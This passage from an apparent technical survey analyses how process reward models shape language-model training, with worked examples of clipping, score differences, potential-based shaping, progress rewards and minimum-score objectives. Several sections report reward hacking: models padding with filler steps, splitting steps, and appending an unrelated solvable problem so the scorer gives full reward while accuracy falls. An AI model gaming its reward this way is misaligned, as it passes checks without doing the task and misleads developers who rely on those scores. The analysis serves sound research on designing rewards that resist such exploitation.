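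Each quantity should be measured separately for correct and incorrect outputs. Suppose correct outputs average 600 tokens and incorrect ones 1,500. If accuracy rises from 40 to 60 per cent, the overall average falls from 1,140 to 960 tokens, even though neither group's average has changed. Correct outputs can also get longer without raising the overall average, if they are still shorter than incorrect ones and make up a larger share of outputs than before.

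Some patterns point to particular causes:

| Pattern in the logs | Likely cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More steps, fewer tokens per step | Filler steps have positive scores | Gao and colleagues |
| Same number of steps, more tokens per step | The scorer prefers long steps | Zheng and colleagues, on fixed text |
| One very long step | The baseline penalises the number of steps | Cheng and colleagues |
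| Very short outputs, high PRM reward, low accuracy | The PRM gives high scores to text that makes no claims | Tiwari and colleagues |
| End-token probability falls early, text continues after the answer | Student and teacher use different end tokens | Yang and colleagues |
| Clipping and repetition jump together | Repetitive text gets higher distillation rewards | Luo and colleagues |

These patterns suggest a cause but don't prove it. In the K2-Horizon run, for example, end-token probability also collapsed late in training, after the student had adopted the teacher's end token. Timing can help distinguish the causes, because a mismatch penalises the student's end token from the first update. A developer can also compare the total probability that the student and teacher assign to all end tokens at the same positions. If the totals are similar but fall on different tokens, the models differ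 in which end token they use, not in how likely they are to stop.

Where the stopping probability is measured also matters. Yang and colleagues recorded it at the last position of every output, including those that had reached the generation limit. A cut-off output often ends mid-sentence, where even a well-functioning model would rarely stop, so a higher clipping ratio alone can lower the average. Measuring each checkpoint on a fixed set of finished solutions, right after the final sentence, avoids this problem.

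Accuracy alone is an unreliable sign that outputs are becoming too long or repetitive. In He and colleagues' distillation runs, the task scores of Intern-S2-Preview rose modestly even as its outputs grew longer and more repetitive. The same problems were more severe in a second student, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, whose scores fell. Reward is even less reliable than accuracy. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) reports that with two kinds of PRM, reward rose quickly as outputs became more repetitive and accuracy declined. A rising reward with flat or falling accuracy is a reason to check the other logs.

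*Linking Process to Outcome* scores repetition by counting recurring short sequences of words. Cheng and colleagues instead took every pair of positions in an output and measured how long the text starting at one matches the text starting at the other. Both methods detect copied wording, but neither reliably detects when a model repeats a point in different words.

### A collapse within five updates

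Problems may appear with little warning, even in detailed logs. Cheng and colleagues tracked about 20 quantities while training Qwen2.5-7B with PURE, their method based on the lowest step score. This run combined PRM scores, at double their usual weight, with a reward for correct answers.

Up to step 360, training remained stable, although incorrect outputs were longer and more repetitive than correct ones. No correct output had reached the generation limit or counted as highly repetitive. At step 361, the answer checker for the first time accepted outputs that were cut off and highly repetitive as correct. Reward and accuracy dropped sharply at step 365. Both correct and incorrect outputs continued to become longer, more repetitive and more often cut off until about step 380.

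Each training step made one update to the weights, so the collapse took at most five updates, or about 2,500 outputs at the batch size Cheng and colleagues give for their experiments. Someone who looked at the charts every hour could easily have missed the warning. An automatic rule based on the clipping ratio among correct outputs could have caught it, because that ratio had been exactly zero until then. A rule based on all outputs would have needed a higher threshold, since long and repetitive wrong answers were already common.

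Cheng and colleagues conclude that the repetitive "correct" outputs caused the collapse by earning positive rewards for repetition. They then gave such outputs a correctness reward of 0 instead of 1, but this didn't help much. The model switched to repeating itself with near-synonyms, which the repetition score did not detect. The change also left in place the scores from the PRM, which had not learned to penalise repetition. The timing supports their explanation, but it remains unproven because no run showed that removing these outputs prevented the collapse.

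This is a single run with unusually strong PRM rewards, so other runs may give more or less warning. It is still a reason to stop runs automatically rather than rely on occasional inspection, and to save checkpoints often. Cheng and colleagues normally saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, which would have let them restart from step 350.

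## Bounding the total: clipped scores and score differences

Padding increases the total reward because each extra step with a positive score adds to the sum. A developer can remove this incentive without improving the scorer by changing how scores become rewards. Gao and colleagues proposed two ways to do this, called Clip and Delta. Clip makes every step reward zero or negative. Delta rewards each step with the difference between its score and the next step's score, so most of the scores cancel when the algorithm adds up the rewards. The idea of making scores cancel comes from older research on *reward shaping*, which means giving an agent extra rewards to guide its learning.

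### Rewards that cancel along the path

Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which extra rewards an agent can receive without any change in which policy is best. They give each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, for example a guess at how close the agent is to its goal. The extra reward for moving from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ is the change in potential:

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

Without discounting, the extra rewards for an output of $T$ tokens add up to

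$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1).$$

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last potentials remain. The total therefore does not depend directly on the number of steps.

Klassen uses this to fix the row of positions where a bonus of 3 for each move right made going back and forth profitable. He gives the positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move right still earns a bonus of 3, but a move left now costs an extra 3, so going right and back loses 2 points instead of gaining 1. The rewards for the cycling agent had no matching penalty.

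Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding a reward of this form leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive factor, no other change preserves the optimal policies in every task, though some may do so in a particular task. Klassen notes that the result also covers policies that aren't optimal. Shaping lowers every policy's value by the same amount, the potential of the starting state, so their ranking doesn't change.

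### The potential of a finished answer

In text generation, all answers to a prompt start from that prompt, so the starting state doesn't affect how they compare, but each finished text is a different end state. If $\Phi$ is the score that a PRM gives to the text so far, the total includes the score of the finished answer, and training will favour answers whose last line scores highly.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains why the remedy is to set the potential of every final state to zero. Each transition subtracts the potential that the previous transition added, but no transition follows the last one, so the potential it added would stay in the total. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the more general condition that this leftover term must not depend on the agent's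 actions.

Suppose the potential is 0.4 for the prompt, 0.6 after the first step and 0.9 after the second, and the third step finishes the answer, which sets the potential to 0. The extra rewards are +0.2, +0.3 and −0.9, which sum to −0.4. A 30-step answer to the same prompt also gets −0.4. The potential must also be set to 0 for outputs that reach the generation limit. If such an output kept its last potential of 0.9, running on until the limit would earn 0.9 more than finishing the answer.

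Potential-based shaping is safe partly because, on average, it doesn't favour one token over another. From position $t$ onward, the extra rewards sum to $-\Phi(s_t)$, which depends only on the text already written and so is the same for every possible next token. The potential therefore acts as a baseline, and a good one can make the updates less noisy. Wiewiora proved a related result in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* for algorithms that learn a value for each action. An agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates as an agent that has no shaping rewards but takes its initial values from the potential.

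### Clip: no reward above zero

Clip does not use differences. It subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each PRM score $R_k$ and replaces any positive result with zero:

$$C_k = \min(R_k - \eta,\ 0).$$

In the table's example, a solution has four steps that score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, and the threshold is 0.7. The table leaves out the correctness reward, which would raise every reward-to-go by the same amount.

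| Step | PRM score | Clip reward | Reward-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The total cannot rise above zero, however many steps the model adds. A filler step like "ready", which scored 0.12 in the padded output from Gao and colleagues, would now lower the total by 0.58. A true but useless statement with a score of 0.95 would leave the total unchanged, so Clip removes the reward for such padding but does not penalize it.

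Rewards that are never positive create termination bias, a pull towards ending early, and its strength depends on the threshold $\eta$. A solution with twenty steps that each score 0.9 loses nothing at $\eta = 0.7$ but loses 2 points at $\eta = 1$, which is two-fifths of the value of a correct answer in these experiments.

Even a moderate threshold makes a failed attempt worse than no attempt. In the nine-step solution from Cheng and colleagues, three planning steps scored well and most of the six solving steps did not. After conversion to a scale from 0 to 1, the planning steps lose nothing at $\eta = 0.7$, and the solving steps lose about 1.7 in total. If failed attempts lose 1.7, successful ones lose nothing and a correct answer adds 5, then stopping after the plan gives a higher expected reward than attempting a solution whenever the chance of success is below about 25 per cent.

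Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, the model in the main experiment, solved 17 per cent of MATH problems before training when it sampled its answers. Training with Clip still stayed stable, so the model's failed solutions probably lost much less than this one. The risk is greater when the problems are harder, the scorer gives lower scores, or the reward for correctness is smaller.

### Delta: each score minus the next

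Delta gives step $k$ of a solution with $K$ steps the reward

$$D_k = \begin{cases} R_k - R_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1,\\ R_k & \text{if } k = K-1,\\ 0 & \text{if } k = K.\end{cases}$$

Gao and colleagues drop the score of the last step because the correctness reward already covers it. The sum of the rewards is

$$(R_1 - R_2) + (R_2 - R_3) + \dots + (R_{K-2} - R_{K-1}) + R_{K-1} = R_1 .$$

The return is therefore the first step's score plus the correctness reward, however long the solution. A developer can also apply Clip first and then take differences of the clipped scores. For the same four steps, the two versions give:

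| Step | PRM score | Delta reward | Reward-to-go | Clip and Delta reward | Reward-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Step 2 gets the highest reward because the step after it is poor, so an algorithm that used only the immediate reward would favour steps that come just before a mistake.

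Adding up the later rewards removes this distortion. The reward-to-go at step $k$ is the correctness reward plus, for every step but the last, $R_k$. Gao and colleagues prove this and present it as an advantage, since future scores no longer affect a step's credit.

The result also means that training does not maximise the return. Counting only later rewards is normally harmless because a token can't affect the rewards before it, but under Delta it can. For example, the score of step 3 is subtracted in the reward of step 2 and added in the reward of step 3. These two terms cancel in the return, but the reward-to-go at step 3 includes only the added one. The update therefore pushes every step but the last towards a higher PRM score, although the return contains only the first step's score.

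This mismatch makes Delta useful. If the algorithm credited every token with the whole return, no step after the first would learn anything from its own PRM score. In effect, Delta trains each step on its own score plus correctness, much as iStar gives each turn of an agent its own advantage.

The update still gives the model some incentive to add steps. Suppose the model has just finished a step and can either stop or start another. The end token gets credit for correctness alone. The first token of a new step gets the same credit plus that step's score, unless the new step is the last. Continuing is therefore worth up to 1 more than stopping, whereas under the raw sum the advantage grows with every step that follows. If the developer applies Clip first, the additional credit is zero or negative, which removes the incentive to continue.

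The cancellation also needs $\gamma = 1$. If the discount applies once per step, the reward-to-go becomes

$$R_k - (1-\gamma)\left(R_{k+1} + \gamma R_{k+2} + \dots + \gamma^{K-k-2}R_{K-1}\right).$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, fifty later steps with scores of 0.9 would subtract about 0.36, which is a mild penalty for writing more.

### Stable training, small gains

In the padding test, the return under Clip fell further as the repetition grew longer. Delta always passes this test because steps after the first cannot change its total. Replacing a correct later step with a mistake would also leave the total unchanged, apart from any loss of the correctness reward. Comparing the reward-to-go at each step is therefore more useful for Delta than a padding test on returns, which is uninformative.

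The training runs are better evidence. They used the same model and PRM as the raw-score run, which collapsed within one epoch. The results below are for MATH after all five epochs.

| Reward in training | Greedy (%) | Sampling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Correctness + Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Correctness + Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Correctness + Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

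Both methods prevented the collapse, but they improved accuracy little over the correctness reward alone. With greedy decoding, Delta gained 0.10 percentage points, or five of the 5,000 problems in the MATH test set. Clip by itself did slightly worse than the correctness reward. The two methods together solved 43 more problems than the correctness reward, a difference that could come from the randomness of training.

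Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison between correctness alone and the combination on five more models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Across all six, greedy accuracy on MATH changed by between −0.42 and +0.86 points, an average gain of about 0.4. Sampled accuracy rose for every model, by 0.41 to 1.84 points and by 1.2 on average, which suggests a small but real effect. The chance that at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct barely changed, and it fell slightly for one model. The step scores seem to have made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve, without helping them solve many new ones.

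### Rewarding progress towards the answer

Clip and Delta still depend on a PRM that can give a true but useless step a high score. A *progress reward* scores a step by how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer. If $V_k$ is that chance after step $k$, the reward is $V_k - V_{k-1}$. A step that raises the chance from 50 to 75 per cent earns 0.25, a mistake that lowers it from 75 to 25 per cent earns −0.5, and a needless remark earns about zero. Adding a constant to every $V_k$ doesn't change the reward.

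Setlur and colleagues (2025) developed this idea in *Rewarding Progress*, where a separate model called a prover estimates progress. Other methods estimate it by having the model in training finish its own partial solutions several times and counting the successes.

A progress reward gives the opposite difference from Delta, because it compares a step with the one before it. This changes what happens under reward-to-go. If $V_K$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, the progress rewards from step $k$ onward sum to

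$$V_K - V_{k-1},$$

which is the outcome reward minus a baseline. Once the algorithm adds up the changes, information about individual steps survives only as a reduction in noise. To give each step its own credit, the developer has to use each change by itself.

Yue, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward*, use changes in accuracy to shorten the outputs of reasoning models. They split the reasoning at sentences with words such as "however", "so" or "wait", and keep a minimum distance between cuts. At each cut they end the reasoning, let the model write several final answers and record the share that are correct. The reward for a segment is the change in this share.

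Most segments don't change accuracy, so most rewards are zero. Yue and colleagues therefore add a look-ahead, which gives a segment with negligible change a reduced copy of the next substantial change within a fixed window. The rewards then no longer sum to the overall change in accuracy. For example, if accuracy is 25 per cent at three cuts in a row and 75 per cent at the next, and the copy shrinks by a factor of 0.9 for each segment of distance, the rewards are about 0.41, 0.45 and 0.5. They sum to 1.36, although accuracy rose by only 0.5, so the two segments before the rise more than double the total. Segments with negligible change before a drop in accuracy lower the total in the same way.

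The results below are for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. MATH-500 is a selection of 500 MATH problems, and lengths are in tokens.

| Training | AIME 2024 (%) | Length | MATH-500 (%) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 12,605 | 82.4 | 4,960 |
| PPO without step rewards | 29.0 | 11,111 | 82.3 | 3,968 |
| PPO + accuracy changes | 28.8 | 8,638 | 81.1 | 2,990 |
| PPO + accuracy changes with look-ahead | 29.2 | 7,065 | 82.2 | 2,400 |
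| Same, with a length penalty | 28.6 | 7,533 | 80.9 | 2,615 |

The full method cut average length by 44 per cent on AIME and 52 per cent on MATH-500 with almost no change in accuracy. Adding an explicit length penalty made outputs slightly longer and less accurate. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the reductions in length were similar, but accuracy fell by about 1 point on both benchmarks.

Cancellation in the total doesn't explain why outputs became shorter. Rewards for plain accuracy changes should act only as a baseline if PPO adds them up in full, yet they made outputs much shorter than ordinary PPO did. This may be because PPO is often set to weight nearby rewards more than distant ones, which lets a single change influence the update. Outputs were shortest with the look-ahead, even though it can reward idle segments. The penalties on idle segments before a drop in accuracy may have mattered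 more, but no experiment isolates them.

Yue and colleagues also used DeepSeek-R1 to look for ineffective steps in 500 solutions. It found some in 312 solutions from the original model and in 126 after training. Longer solutions have more steps that could be ineffective, so any reduction in length would explain part of this decline.

### A zero total with a nonzero update

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, object that having the changes in potential sum to zero does not by itself constrain the update. In their example, the potential goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0 over a two-token output, so the changes are +1 and −1. If each token gets its own change as credit, the update still makes the first token more probable and the second less probable. An outcome reward could not produce this update, since it gives both tokens the same credit.

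The example is consistent with the theorem on potential-based shaping, which concerns how policies rank by return. Under reward-to-go, the two credits would be 0 and −1, which depend only on the text before each token, so their effect averages out over many samples. If a developer instead credits each token with its own change in potential, the effect may not average out. The update can still be good if the potential is the model's true chance of success, because each change then estimates how much better the step was than the model's usual continuation.

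Singh and colleagues tested this favourable case on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They divided each output into six segments and estimated the chance of success at each of the five cuts from four sampled continuations. A segment's credit was the change in that chance. They then centred the credits within each output, so that they summed to zero at every length, and added them to the ordinary GRPO advantage with a weight $\alpha$.

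The researchers checked the direction of the update before looking at accuracy. They removed the part that an outcome reward could also have produced and compared the rest with an independent estimate of the direction that raises accuracy fastest. The average cosine similarity was 0.84, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

Ordinary GRPO raised greedy accuracy by 5.6 percentage points in 32 updates. Adding the credits with a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 changed this gain by less than a point, and a statistical test with 14 pairs of runs ruled out differences larger than 3 points. With a weight of 5, accuracy ended 12.4 points below ordinary GRPO and lower than before training.

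Longer outputs did not cause the harm. On a fixed set of 100 problems, accuracy in a high-weight run fell from 25 to 12 per cent, while response length stayed within 1 per cent of the low-weight runs. The model's next-token probabilities became much more spread out, and its KL divergence from the initial model was about 30 times as large as in the low-weight runs. The update direction stayed close to the estimated best direction throughout.

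At a weight of 4, credits shuffled randomly among the segments of each output harmed accuracy less than credits left in their proper places. Final accuracy was about 7 points higher with shuffled credits in a comparison of five pairs of runs. The properly placed credits may have moved the model further because they pushed it consistently in one direction. Singh and colleagues consider over-optimisation of the reward a possible explanation but do not establish it.

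Outputs had little room to grow in this experiment. The limit was 380 tokens, and in a related study with the same model and limit, 73 per cent of the untrained model's samples reached it. The runs show that a zero-sum reward can ruin a model without changing output length. They are weaker evidence that such a reward would not affect length if the model could write more.

Singh and colleagues also computed score differences with other scorers. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, accuracy was 0.9 points below ordinary GRPO at a weight of 0.5 and 13.3 points below at a weight of 5. The places where they split the outputs did not match the step boundaries the PRM was built for, which may have weakened it. A separate prover model, similar to the approach in *Rewarding Progress*, gave an average gain of 5.1 points over three runs, but this fell to 2.3 points over eight runs, with a confidence interval that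 included zero.

### The cost of measuring progress

Sampling continuations is expensive. In a second set of experiments with a lower learning rate, the continuations made up 91 per cent of all generated tokens. With the same number of tokens, ordinary GRPO made 584 updates and GRPO with progress credits made 50. The comparison therefore depends on what the experimenter holds equal:

| Held equal | Progress credits compared with ordinary GRPO |
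|---|---|
| Number of updates | 1.5 points higher |
| Training time | 7.8 points lower |
| Generated tokens | 14.3 points lower |

One continuation per cut instead of four reduced the deficit to 6.8 points at equal tokens and 2.2 at equal training time.

An alternative that takes less compute is to predict the chance of success from the model's internal activations. Singh and colleagues used such a predictor in two ways, matching the two uses of differences described above. The first version credited each segment with the change in its predicted value. The second subtracted the predicted value from the final reward, as a baseline. At equal tokens, over 24 pairs of runs, the first version scored 0.4 points below ordinary GRPO, a difference that could be chance, and the second scored 0.7 points above it. Fitting the predictor took extra time, and at equal training time both versions scored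 below GRPO.

The method of Yue and colleagues requires similar extra computation, since it generates several answers at every cut, and they compared methods after equal numbers of training steps. But they aimed to shorten outputs, which saves computation each time someone uses the model, so the saving could eventually exceed the extra computation used in training.

Singh and colleagues tested dense rewards on outputs of at most 768 tokens. Progress rewards may help more in long agent runs, where credit assignment is harder, but generating continuations from the middle of such a run would also take far more compute.

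## Replacing the sum: averages, minimums and step counts

Clip and Delta change the step scores but still sum them. Other methods replace the sum with the average or the lowest step score. The average and the minimum always stay within the range of the step scores, so if a PRM scores steps between 0 and 1, the value of a solution is also between 0 and 1, however many steps it has. That value can still depend on length, and these replacements differ in the number of steps they favour.

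### The share of correct steps

Suppose a PRM marks each step as correct or incorrect, and the reward is the share of correct steps. A solution with 7 correct steps out of 10 gets 0.70. If the model adds 10 trivial correct steps, 17 of its 20 steps are correct and the reward rises to 0.85, although the three mistakes are still there.

Adding a step with score $s$ to a solution of $K$ steps with average score $\bar R$ changes the average by

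$$\frac{s - \bar R}{K+1}.$$

When the new step scores above the average, as in this example, it raises the average by less the longer the solution already is, whereas under a sum the hundredth filler step adds as much reward as the first. If every step already scores 1, padding can't raise the average, so there is an incentive to pad only when the PRM considers some steps flawed.

Averaging step scores also discourages difficult steps. If the steps so far average 0.9 and a necessary calculation has an expected score of 0.6, writing the calculation lowers the expected average, even if the model can't solve the problem without it. The model can also raise its average by splitting correct steps into smaller ones. Four correct steps and one wrong one average 0.80, but if the model divides each correct step into four, 16 of 17 steps are correct and the average is 0.94.

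### From 19 steps to 39

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of step inflation in *ScalePRM*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, using a PRM that is a language model. The PRM writes a short check of every step, marks the step correct or incorrect, and ends with a verdict $y$ of 1 or 0 on the whole solution. To train this PRM without known answers, they had another model check each solution 16 times and took the majority judgement on each step.

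One of their rewards combined the verdict with the share of correct steps. If $k$ of $n$ steps are correct and the output has a valid format, the reward is

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y .$$

The reward and the average number of steps both rose steadily during training. In one example, the model has to find every number base $b$ above 9 in which 17 divides 97, and add them up. After 80 training steps, it solved the problem in 19 reasoning steps. After 270, it used 39. The early solution converted the two numbers to ordinary notation in two steps, and the later one took nine steps to do the same. Both gave the correct answer, 70.

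The longer solution also contains a slip. It establishes that $b + 7$ must be greater than 16, lists 14 as a possible value anyway, and then rules it out. If the PRM marks one step as wrong, the reward falls by about 0.021 in a 19-step solution and by 0.010 in a 39-step one, so writing twice as many steps halves the penalty for a mistake.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group, so the share of correct steps can matter despite its weight of only 0.4. Raising the share from 0.70 to 0.85 adds 0.06 to the reward, while a favourable verdict adds 0.6. But when all answers to a problem get the same verdict, their rewards differ only by the share of correct steps. Two rejected solutions with shares of 0.70 and 0.85 earn 0.28 and 0.34, which GRPO turns into advantages of −1 and +1, the same as a wrong and a correct answer would get. Lowering the weight would therefore do little on problems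 that the model always or never solves.

Rahman and colleagues compared the average accuracy of four ways of using the PRM on MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. Using the verdict alone gave 41.13 per cent. Adding the share of correct steps gave the lowest accuracy of the four.

The best result, 44.0 per cent, came from a method called selective advantage. It gives every token the advantage from the verdict, then sets that advantage to zero in any step where the PRM's judgement conflicts with it. The model is therefore not penalised for correct steps in a solution with a negative advantage, or rewarded for incorrect steps in one with a positive advantage. The lead of about 3 points over the verdict alone is weak evidence that the method is better, because each AIME competition has only 30 problems.

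Selective advantage contains no average, but without a penalty on the number of steps it lengthened solutions even more. Rahman and colleagues explain that the PRM performed poorly on long solutions and marked few of their steps as incorrect. The model could benefit from this because, under the formula, if the PRM rejects a 40-step solution but finds only one faulty step, the update discourages that step and not the other 39.

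A reward based only on the verdict doesn't depend on the step count, but the model still padded its outputs. In runs without strict format rules, it attempted the problem, then added an unrelated problem it could solve. The PRM scored the added problem and gave full reward. In one case, the model answered 2.5 to a question about walking speeds whose answer is 204, then multiplied a small matrix by a number, twice. With two kinds of PRM, the reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to nearly zero. The remedy was to reject any output with more than one answer or with text after the answer.

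### Collapse into a single step

The last of the four methods had the opposite effect on the step count. It comes from earlier research, and Rahman and colleagues call it the Global Step-Reward. Each step earns $+1$ if it is correct and $-1$ if it is not, divided by the number of steps in the solution:

$$r_k = \frac{c_k}{K}, \qquad c_k \in \{+1, -1\}.$$

As in the step-score version of GRPO, the algorithm then normalises these rewards over all steps in the group, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and adds them up from step $k$ onward:

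$$A_k = \sum_{j=k}^{K} \frac{r_j - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

This credit has a weight of 0.2 in the final advantage, and the verdict has 0.8.

Suppose a group contains two fully correct solutions, one with a single step and one with four. The single step has a reward of 1 and each of the four steps has a reward of 0.25, so both solutions total 1. The mean over all five steps is 0.4. The algorithm subtracts this mean once from the short solution, which leaves $1 - 0.4 = +0.6$, and four times from the long one, which leaves $4 \times (0.25 - 0.4) = -0.6$. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.3, gives a credit of +2 for the first step of the short solution and −2 for the first step of the long one.

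Both solutions get the same verdict, so it contributes nothing to the advantage. The tokens at the start receive +0.4 in the one-step solution and −0.4 in the four-step solution, although both solutions are entirely correct.

If every step in a group is correct, the pooled mean is one divided by the average number of steps, $1/\overline{K}$. Before the division by $\sigma$, the first step of a solution then gets

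$$1 - \frac{K}{\overline{K}} .$$

A solution with fewer steps than average gets positive credit, and one with more gets negative credit. Each update lowers the average, so solutions in the next group need fewer steps to get positive credit, and this continues until every solution has one step. If every step is wrong, the signs reverse and longer solutions get higher credit. The tendency towards fewer steps therefore depends on most steps being correct, which is common for a model that already solves many of its training problems.

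The model in the experiment, which had learned to put each step between a pair of tags, did collapse to one step by putting the entire solution between a single pair. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the division by the step count, because a single step earns 1/1 while each of several steps earns only a fraction. But the fractions add up to the same total, so division alone can't favour the one-step solution at the first step. It can favour that solution at later steps, because each step is credited only with the rewards from that step onwards. Without the subtraction, the four steps would get credits of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, while every token of the one-step solution would get 1.

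A flaw in the PRM increased the reward for the shortcut. The PRM still tried to divide the text between the tags into several steps, and usually marked the first as correct. A model that used one pair of tags could therefore earn the full step reward for a sound opening, whatever followed. The subtraction, the uneven credit and this flaw all encourage the model to use a single step, and no experiment separates their effects. The method reached 41.19 per cent accuracy, practically the same as using the verdict alone.

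### A baseline subtracted once per step

PURE, the method based on the lowest step score, had the same difficulty with one choice of baseline. Cheng and colleagues considered subtracting the average reward per step in the other answers to a problem from each step's reward before adding up. They found that this baseline penalised answers with more steps.

Suppose two solutions are equally good, and each has a total process reward of 0.6, but one has 2 steps and the other 6. The average per step is 0.3 in the short solution and 0.1 in the long one. Each solution loses the other's average once for every step it contains:

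$$0.6 - 2 \times 0.1 = +0.4, \qquad 0.6 - 6 \times 0.3 = -1.2 .$$

If both totals were −0.6, the results would be −0.4 and +1.2, and the longer solution would come out ahead.

The software that Cheng and colleagues use treats every blank line as the end of a step, so the model learned to write no blank lines. In one of their examples, the model has to find the median to the base of a triangle with two sides of 34 and a base of 32. It writes a long solution with no blank lines and gives $\sqrt{545}$, about 23.3, but the correct answer is 30. The model goes wrong early on, when it places two of the sides at a right angle. Because the PRM gives the whole text one score, that score doesn't show where the mistake is. The model still writes as many tokens, and the developer has lost the benefit of scoring steps.

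The recommended version of PURE computes each token's reward-to-go first and then subtracts one baseline from it, so the baseline counts once at every token, however many steps follow. The baseline is the sum of the rewards-to-go of all tokens in another answer, divided by the generation limit because dividing by that answer's length would introduce a new dependence on length. The baseline is therefore small when answers are short. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, an 800-token answer whose tokens all have a reward-to-go of 0.6 gives a baseline of about 0.06.

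### The lowest score

PURE treats a solution as only as good as its worst step. Developers had already used this rule to choose the best of several finished solutions, and Cheng and colleagues made it the objective of training:

$$\text{maximise} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\min(R_1, \dots, R_K)\right].$$

If step $w$ has the lowest score, the reward-to-go is

$$G_k = \begin{cases} \min(R_k, \dots, R_K) & \text{if } k \le w,\\ 0 & \text{if } k > w.\end{cases}$$

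Every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one gets that step's score, because those steps led to it. Later steps get nothing, because they can't change the minimum.

To avoid rewriting their training software, they multiply each score by a weight and add up the results as usual:

$$R_k^{*} = \frac{e^{-R_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-R_j/\tau}}\; R_k .$$

The weights sum to 1 and are largest for the lowest scores. As the temperature $\tau$ approaches zero, the lowest-scoring step gets all the weight and the total becomes the minimum. As $\tau$ grows, the weights become equal and the total becomes the average.

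The table applies the rule to the failed solution from the section on padding. In that solution, three planning steps score well and most of the six solving steps do not. Under the sum, the planning steps had positive credit of up to 2.54. Cheng and colleagues print the credits for $\tau = 1$, and the same formula gives those for $\tau = 0.1$, the value they used in training.

| Step | PRM score | Exact minimum | $\tau = 0.1$ | $\tau = 1$ |
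|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | −0.70 | −0.66 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.70 | −0.66 | −0.19 |
| 3 | 0.99 | −0.70 | −0.66 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.70 | −0.66 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −0.70 | −0.66 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.58 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.58 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.05 |

All the credits are now negative or zero, so the update no longer teaches the model to plan without solving. But the rule assigns blame for mistakes less precisely. The planning steps get as much blame as the errors that follow them, while steps 8 and 9, which are also wrong, get almost none.

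Training with this rule gave good results on three starting models. The figures are the average accuracy, in per cent, of each run's best checkpoint on five mathematical benchmarks. The runs in the last column also used a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the training problems.

| Starting model | Before training | Correctness only | PRM only, lowest score | PRM and some correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
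| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Runs with PRM scores reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30 per cent as many training steps as runs rewarded for correctness alone.

The highest average, 53.3 per cent, depends heavily on AMC 2023, a benchmark with 40 problems, where the combined reward scored 82.5 per cent and the other two methods scored 60.0. On the remaining four benchmarks, the combined reward averaged 46.0 per cent and the others 45.4 and 45.3. For the other two starting models, the combined reward also had the best average, by 2 to 3 points, and AMC 2023 did not contribute to its lead over the next-best method. The combined reward probably does improve scores, but by less than the gap between 48.3 and 53.3.

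At the temperature used in training, padding can still raise the value of a solution. Suppose the worst step scores 0.6 and the model adds filler steps that score 0.9. At $\tau = 0.1$, each filler step has about a twentieth of the weight of the worst step. Ten of them raise the value from 0.60 to 0.70, and a hundred raise it to 0.85. At $\tau = 0.01$, a hundred filler steps would barely change the value. The risk is greatest when the PRM's scores are close together, because the weights are then similar.

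Cheng and colleagues compared three temperatures on Qwen2.5-7B with the combined reward. Average accuracy was 45.6 per cent at 0.1 and 42.8 per cent at both 0.01 and 1. On all five benchmarks, the scores for 0.1 match those in their main results for the PRM alone, so one of the two sets may be mislabelled. The comparison covers only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether temperature affects length.

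### More steps, more chances of a low score

With an exact minimum, adding steps can never raise the value of a solution and may lower it. Suppose the PRM gives each step a low score with a probability of 5 per cent, independently of the others. The chance that a solution has no low score is $0.95^K$:

| Steps | Chance of no low score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 40 | 13% |

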